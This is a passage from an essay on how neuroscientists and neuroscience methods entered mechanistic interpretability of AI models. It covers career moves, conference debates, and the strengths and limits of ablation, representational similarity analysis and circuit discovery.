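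Instead, the model seems to have done much of the computation in advance. In the branching maze, it needs to turn into a left or right branch at only six locations, and everywhere else it can usually do well by going back towards the entrance. While processing the log, the model marked the memories that lay on the path to the reward. When it had to move, it looked for a marked memory of its current location and went back if there was none. A memory therefore held the result of a calculation as well as the original event. Fang and Rajan propose that animals' memories may work this way too.

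They also found that the model relied mainly on memories near its own location and near the goal, much like those the hippocampus replays in rodents. The study didn't record from any animals, so this is so far a resemblance and a prediction. But it shows what a memory researcher could bring to interpretability, such as a hypothesis about what the stored items are for and ready-made tasks to test it. Fang's job at Goodfire is somewhat different, as she works on models trained on scientific data to make discoveries from what they have learned.

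### How many came from neuroscience?

When an interviewer on the Sequoia Capital podcast asked Ho whether anyone could really understand a large language model, he said that many people in mechanistic interpretability had started out in computational neuroscience or cognitive science. They were used to struggling for any signal from a single brain cell, he said, so complete access to a network gave them a huge advantage. Ho gave no count, and he was making the case for his company to an audience of investors and founders. His remark is evidence only of how the field looked to someone who recruits for it.

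Several people in interpretability came from fields other than neuroscience. Adam Jermyn, who scored the features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, was an astronomer. So was Stefan Heimersheim, a joint first author of the original parameter decomposition paper, whose doctorate was in astronomy at Cambridge. Deng (2024) reported in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* that two of Goodfire's three founders, Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruiting company. Goodfire's description of its team mentions interpretability researchers, professors on leave and engineers, but not neuroscientists. In a job advertisement, Anthropic compared its interpretability work to doing "biology" or "neuroscience" on neural networks, but the comparison describes the work and doesn't show who was hired.

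Google DeepMind is the weakest case for Ho's remark, even though the company has employed neuroscientists for years. One of them, Kim Stachenfeld, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Princeton. She develops models of the brain inspired by AI and uses AI to analyse brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Kim Stachenfeld*. Fang and Rajan drew on her theory that the hippocampus forms a predictive map. The main purpose of her research is to understand brains.

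DeepMind's interpretability team is separate. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's third founder, started it before he left DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who now leads it, had previously earned a degree at Cambridge, done research internships and worked with Olah at Anthropic (Filan, 2023). There is no well-documented case of a neuroscientist joining this team between 2022 and 2025. The nearest is Stephanie Chan, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and studies in-context learning at DeepMind. She compares her approach to the way neuroscientists study brains, but her own biography does not list her as a member of Nanda's team.

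Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist, leads OpenAI's interpretability team. His MATS profile mentions his earlier career only briefly and stresses simple, practical methods for making models safer. His colleague Tom Dupré la Tour trained in signal processing, then joined Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley in 2019, where he used deep learning to build encoding models, which predict brain activity from what a person sees or reads. He now works on language models, whose activations he calls "silicon brain recordings". OpenAI has also hired neuroscientists for other safety work, including Akshay Jagadeesh, a former postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Medical School, whom MATS lists under evaluations and alignment training.

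Shai, who had reproduced Conjecture's test, co-founded Simplex, which studies how AI systems represent the world, and now leads its research. After a doctorate at Caltech, he spent more than a decade in experimental and computational neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. According to his MATS profile, he changed fields because he was concerned about AI safety.

These careers support a narrower claim than Ho's. Neuroscientists have reached senior positions at several organisations, and a few of them did early work on the field's main method. Some also know one another, which may make a small group seem larger to an insider than it is. For example, Fang and Rajan thanked Lindsey for his comments, and Stachenfeld has a post at the Columbia centre where both Lindsey and Fang trained.

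### Money and other motives

In *Now hiring*, a November report for the news site Semafor, Jones (2025) called neuroscientist the hottest job at AI companies. She described the companies' high salaries and interest in energy efficiency and interpretability, as well as cuts to US research funding. The Transmitter had estimated in June that the cuts included $323 million in neuroscience grants from the National Institutes of Health. Matthew Law of OpenAI told Jones that companies were recruiting a broader range of researchers partly because they were running out of AI developers.

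Her main example, Aldo Battista, did not go into interpretability. At New York University, he had studied how the brain chooses between options. In September 2025 he joined Meta to work on the networks that recommend content on social media. He wanted to have an effect on people, and he liked being able to measure immediately whether a small change had improved the algorithm. Interpretability researchers are therefore competing with other parts of the same industry for neuroscientists, and a general rise in hiring is a poor measure of how many chose interpretability.

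The funding cuts also came too late to explain the best-known moves. Bricken and Lindsey were at Anthropic before 2025, and Bricken had given up a government fellowship to go there. The timing fits Fang's move better, but she has not publicly cited money as a reason. The cuts may matter more for neuroscientists who move later. In The Transmitter's *How will the field's relationship to industry change over the next decade?* (2025), most neuroscientists surveyed expected closer ties with companies. Many thought falling public funding would be one cause, and several wanted graduate programmes to prepare students for jobs outside universities.

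Neuroscience projects also recruit interpretability researchers. The Enigma Project, a non-profit at Stanford that launched in 2024 with $30 million, builds large AI models of brain activity. It advertised for a research engineer specialising in mechanistic interpretability to find the circuits inside those models. Neuroscientists can therefore use the new methods while still studying the brain. The Kempner Institute's *A Beautiful Puzzle* describes the career of Thomas Fel, who has worked between the two fields. He studied for his doctorate with a visual neuroscientist at Brown, became interested in interpretability after reading an article in *Distill*, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, and went on to analyse vision models at Harvard.

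### From the workshops to Cosyne

The two fields also overlapped at conferences, though often through people who attended both kinds of event. In April 2025, Fang organised a workshop on agent-based models at Cosyne, the annual Computational and Systems Neuroscience meeting and the largest in its field. The workshop's themes included planning and embodiment. Later that year, Heimersheim helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Fang had a paper there on decoding a language model's encoded reasoning, and Olah spoke remotely in a session called *Reflections on Interpretability*.

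Olah made a more direct appeal at Cosyne 2026 in Lisbon, which drew 1,366 people. He had planned to attend but gave his keynote by video because Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online. The fullest public account is *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, which an attendee wrote about a month later, partly from notes.

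Olah told the audience that AI was at too precarious a point for a normal lecture, and that they had "two to three years" to influence what happened. He listed fears including AI-assisted authoritarian government, new weapons and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He then described Anthropic's research on emotion concepts and urged the neuroscientists to help. He argued that they had the right skills and that language models were easier to study than brains, so if researchers could not understand the models, they probably could not understand brains either. Near the end, he showed a photograph of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who left fascist Italy with his family, and said he felt a kinship with him.

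The attendee thought the talk was poorly received. The audience applauded a hostile question, and people posted memes in the conference chat, which someone at dinner later said was in poor taste. The attendee was exasperated by the claim that a few AI researchers should make decisions affecting everyone else, but thought Olah was right about the technical advantages.

The attendee mainly disagreed about what the audience wanted. Ten years earlier, people could enter neuroscience to study intelligence in general or to understand the brain, with little need to choose between the two. Since then, many people interested in intelligent systems have gone into AI, where there is also far more money. Those who remain tend to care about brains and animals for their own sake, so an easier system to study has limited appeal. The attendee was "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than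 the superhuman variety".

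## How far neuroscience supplied the methods, and how well they work

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, because it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple connected units. People often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic theories and methods.

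Sharkey's list of ideas inherited from neuroscience includes that networks represent things at all, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can share the same neurons by adding together. Interpretability researchers search for the inputs that most excite a neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. They also ablate, or disable, parts of a network, much as neuroscientists burn or cool brain tissue. Sparse coding is the clearest borrowed method. The two fields also consider similar findings publishable, such as a brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston and an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump.

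Sharkey gives "mixed selectivity" as an example of something the field failed to borrow from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had been observing cells with this property since perhaps 1998, but as far as he knows, researchers first identified polysemantic neurons in deep networks in 2016. These neurons became the field's main obstacle. When Adam Shai of Simplex questioned parts of the essay, Sharkey replied that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not "a huge amount". He thinks interpretability has since largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of useful ideas.

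His own dates suggest that knowing about sparse coding earlier might have saved the field several years. The method was already over twenty years old when Olah drew attention to polysemantic neurons in 2018, but the field did not settle on it as a remedy until about 2023. Researchers would still have needed the computing power to run it on billions of examples, though.

A commenter with a neuroscience background doubted that these ideas belong to neuroscience. Most of them date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped much more, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked for a time in a psychology department. The commenter also thought that interpretability researchers would have come up with ablation anyway, since scientists in nearly every field turn things up or down to see what happens. Neuroscience departments kept thinking about the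 shared ideas while computer science departments set them aside. But the commenter was unsure how many advances in computational neuroscience between 1990 and 2020 had contributed anything, though at least sparse coding did.

The dispute is partly about labels. Many connectionists were psychologists or computer scientists, and Sharkey accepts that one could just as well call interpretability a branch of machine learning. The Transmitter points out that machine learning researchers often reinvent neuroscientists' tools without knowing it, so resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. Sparse coding has a documented route from neuroscience to machine learning, but machine learning researchers could have arrived at ablation on their own.

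Shai was more concerned with whether neuroscience's methods were worth adopting. Sharkey had written that computational neuroscience had not made much progress because brains are so hard to study. Shai thinks neuroscientists also lack the right framework. As weak evidence, he pointed to the limited progress researchers have made with neuroscience's approach, even though they have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on for several years. Sharkey expects the right framework to be closer to current ideas than Shai does.

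They also discussed a 2013 paper by David Sussillo and Omri Barak on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Sharkey thought interpretability researchers had overlooked it because it was close to neuroscience. Shai had a simpler explanation, which was that its technique works only on recurrent networks, and most image networks are not recurrent. Sussillo has since described how neuroscience and AI grew apart and where they might still meet in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026).

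### Comparing two systems

Some methods from neuroscience are for comparing systems, not for taking them apart. A brain and a language model have no neurons in common, so nobody can compare them neuron by neuron. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by asking whether both systems treat the same pairs of inputs as alike or different. In an invented example, two systems with two neurons each see four pictures, and a researcher records these activations:

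| Picture | System A, neuron 1 | System A, neuron 2 | System B, neuron 1 | System B, neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Wolf | 0 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Car | 20 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Van | 20 | 15 | 25 | 12 |

Four pictures make six pairs. For each pair, the researcher calculates the straight-line distance between the two sets of activations. In system A, dog and wolf are 15 apart, as are car and van. Dog and car are 20 apart, as are wolf and van. Dog and van are 25 apart, as are wolf and car. System B gives the same six distances, so the two systems match perfectly.

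But their neurons behave quite differently. In system A, the first neuron responds only to vehicles, and the second only to the larger picture of each kind. Neither neuron in system B has such a simple meaning. The match shows that both systems separate these four pictures to the same degree, but not that they compute the differences in the same way or that anything later in either system uses them. The result also depends on which pictures are used. If all the animals stood on grass and all the vehicles on tarmac, a system that responded only to the background could look much like one that recognised animals.

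The method could still help researchers study universality, because it lets them compare separately trained models without first matching up their neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists such comparisons among techniques for observing representations, and distinguishes these techniques from mechanistic interpretability, which works upwards from a network's basic components. Researchers usually have to intervene on a component to find out what it does.

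### What ablation can miss

Suppose a language model refuses a dangerous request whenever either of two neurons fires, and both fire. If a researcher ablates only one of them, the model still refuses. Anyone testing one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both would end the refusals.

Testing every combination of neurons is not a practical solution to this problem, because there are too many. With 20 neurons, there are 20 single ablations, 190 pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets, counting the one that leaves every neuron on. At one test per second, testing every subset would take 12 days. Each extra neuron doubles the time, so 30 neurons would take 34 years. Even the tiny model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had far more neurons than that.

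Ablation can also make a part look more specialised than it is. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record every transistor and remove any of them.

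They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so they tested whether each game would start. Removing a single transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors were needed for only one or two of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. A neuroscientist who interpreted the results like those from an animal might wrongly conclude that some were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

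Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that those transistors did not directly control that brightness. They also used dimensionality reduction to summarise the whole chip's activity in six signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the chip's operation, but finding them does not explain how it processes information. When they tried to infer which areas of the chip influence which others, they got some connections right and missed others.

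Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of a microprocessor, noiseless recordings and perfect control, all of which neuroscientists usually lack. Their study is the best reason to doubt that full access is enough to understand a system. But they could test only three behaviours, and thought that lesions would have been more informative if the chip could have repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers studying a language model can come close to this by comparing prompts that differ in one word. Jonas and Kording also only removed transistors, whereas Anthropic's researchers added a new word as well in the rhyme-planning experiment. A mistaken explanation is less likely to pass that test by luck.

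### Hard searches and false findings

The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* discusses the microprocessor study alongside newer results from machine learning. Rakaar (2026), in *causality, prediction in neuro, ai*, identifies its author as Samuel Gershman, a professor of psychology at Harvard. Gershman argues that a causal relation is one that still holds when somebody intervenes. The drug L-DOPA, for example, relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. A headache may predict that the symptoms will improve, but taking a painkiller for it should not undo the improvement. Researchers need interventions to tell causes from mere predictors, but Gershman worries that they may need too many and may misread the results.

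The first worry has mathematical support. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that studying a neural circuit would remain computationally hard even if researchers overcame the practical obstacles, and that settling for an approximate answer would not avoid the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses more specific questions, such as which is the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour without the rest. Many of these questions turned out to be intractable, although some more modest ones did not.

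Results of this kind concern the worst case. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists assume, no method can work quickly on every possible network. The proofs don't establish whether circuits in the networks people actually train are that hard to find. Researchers can also guess how a model works and test the guess directly, which takes far fewer experiments than an exhaustive search, but they may never think of the right guess.

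Gershman's second worry is that an intervention can produce exactly the expected effect and still identify the wrong part of the model. In an invented example, one neuron is at 1 when the text is French and −1 when it is English, but no later part of the model uses it. A second neuron is always at 0, but later parts do use it and would switch the output to French if it reached 1. The model normally chooses its language by some other mechanism.

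A researcher suspects that an equal mixture of the two neurons represents the language, and copies the amount of that mixture from a French text into an English one. The activations are (1, 0) for the French text and (−1, 0) for the English text. Copying the mixture adds 1 to both neurons, so the English activations become (0, 1). This turns on the second neuron, which makes the model write French. The result seems to confirm the researcher's theory, but the mixture only combines the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, with the second, which is never on in normal use. Researchers can catch the mistake by testing the two neurons separately.

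Other experiments on artificial networks have shown that researchers can change a specific behaviour by editing weights outside the part of the network that an earlier test had linked to it, according to The Transmitter. Changing a behaviour by editing certain weights is therefore poor evidence that those weights normally produce it. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to change the behaviour.

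Gershman also warns about dimensionality reduction. Suppose one neuron ranges from −10 to 10 on the training texts while another ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, with the same pattern of variation. A summary that keeps only the first neuron captures 99.99% of the variation. If new texts drive the second neuron to 10, the summary misses a large change in the model. This danger is greatest in safety work, where people often want to know how a model will act in situations unlike its training. A sparse autoencoder could fail similarly, because its dictionary is also learned from a sample of texts.

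Even when every experiment works, the explanation may not be unique. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers can arrive at several different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they analyse the model. For instance, they have to decide in advance what the smallest parts are, and they usually assume that each part does only one thing. One response is to give up on finding the single true circuit and judge an explanation by whether it helps researchers predict and control what the model does. This is reasonable for many practical purposes, but less ambitious than recovering the program inside the network.

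### What full access changes

Engineers understand the 6502 microprocessor without tracking each transistor. They know what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and how its adders and registers carry out that procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr similarly divided the study of brains into the levels of computation, algorithm and physical implementation. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposed studying artificial networks at the same three levels, with different tools for each. For example, representational similarity analysis belongs to the level of algorithm and representation, while ablation belongs to implementation, so a researcher would not expect ablation alone to reveal how a model works.

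*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) considers several ways that neuroscience might make AI safer and devotes a chapter to interpretability. Interpretability researchers don't have to deal with noise, so they probably need neuroscientists' statistical methods less than their experience in designing experiments and choosing a level of description. Both proposals now look like early versions of a wider change, which includes Anthropic's recent move towards other levels of description.

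Full access to an artificial network removes some of the weaknesses these methods have in brains. A lesion in an animal may damage neighbouring tissue, and other regions may gradually take over the lost function. In an artificial network, a researcher can ablate exactly one neuron, and the network cannot relearn the function while its weights are fixed. Researchers can also build test cases whose answers they already know, as Sharkey and his colleagues did with artificial activations. This is close to Jonas and Kording's recommendation that neuroscientists first try their methods on a man-made system where they can check the answer.

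Better measurements cannot remove redundancy, false localisation or rival explanations, because bad measurements do not cause them. Researchers have to design experiments that account for these problems, for example by ablating parts together, testing an explanation on unfamiliar inputs, and checking that an intervention does not rely on a part of the model that is normally inactive. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a stricter approach, using automated methods that find circuits with provable guarantees. The guarantees cover only the inputs and interventions that researchers specify, so researchers still have to decide which ones matter.
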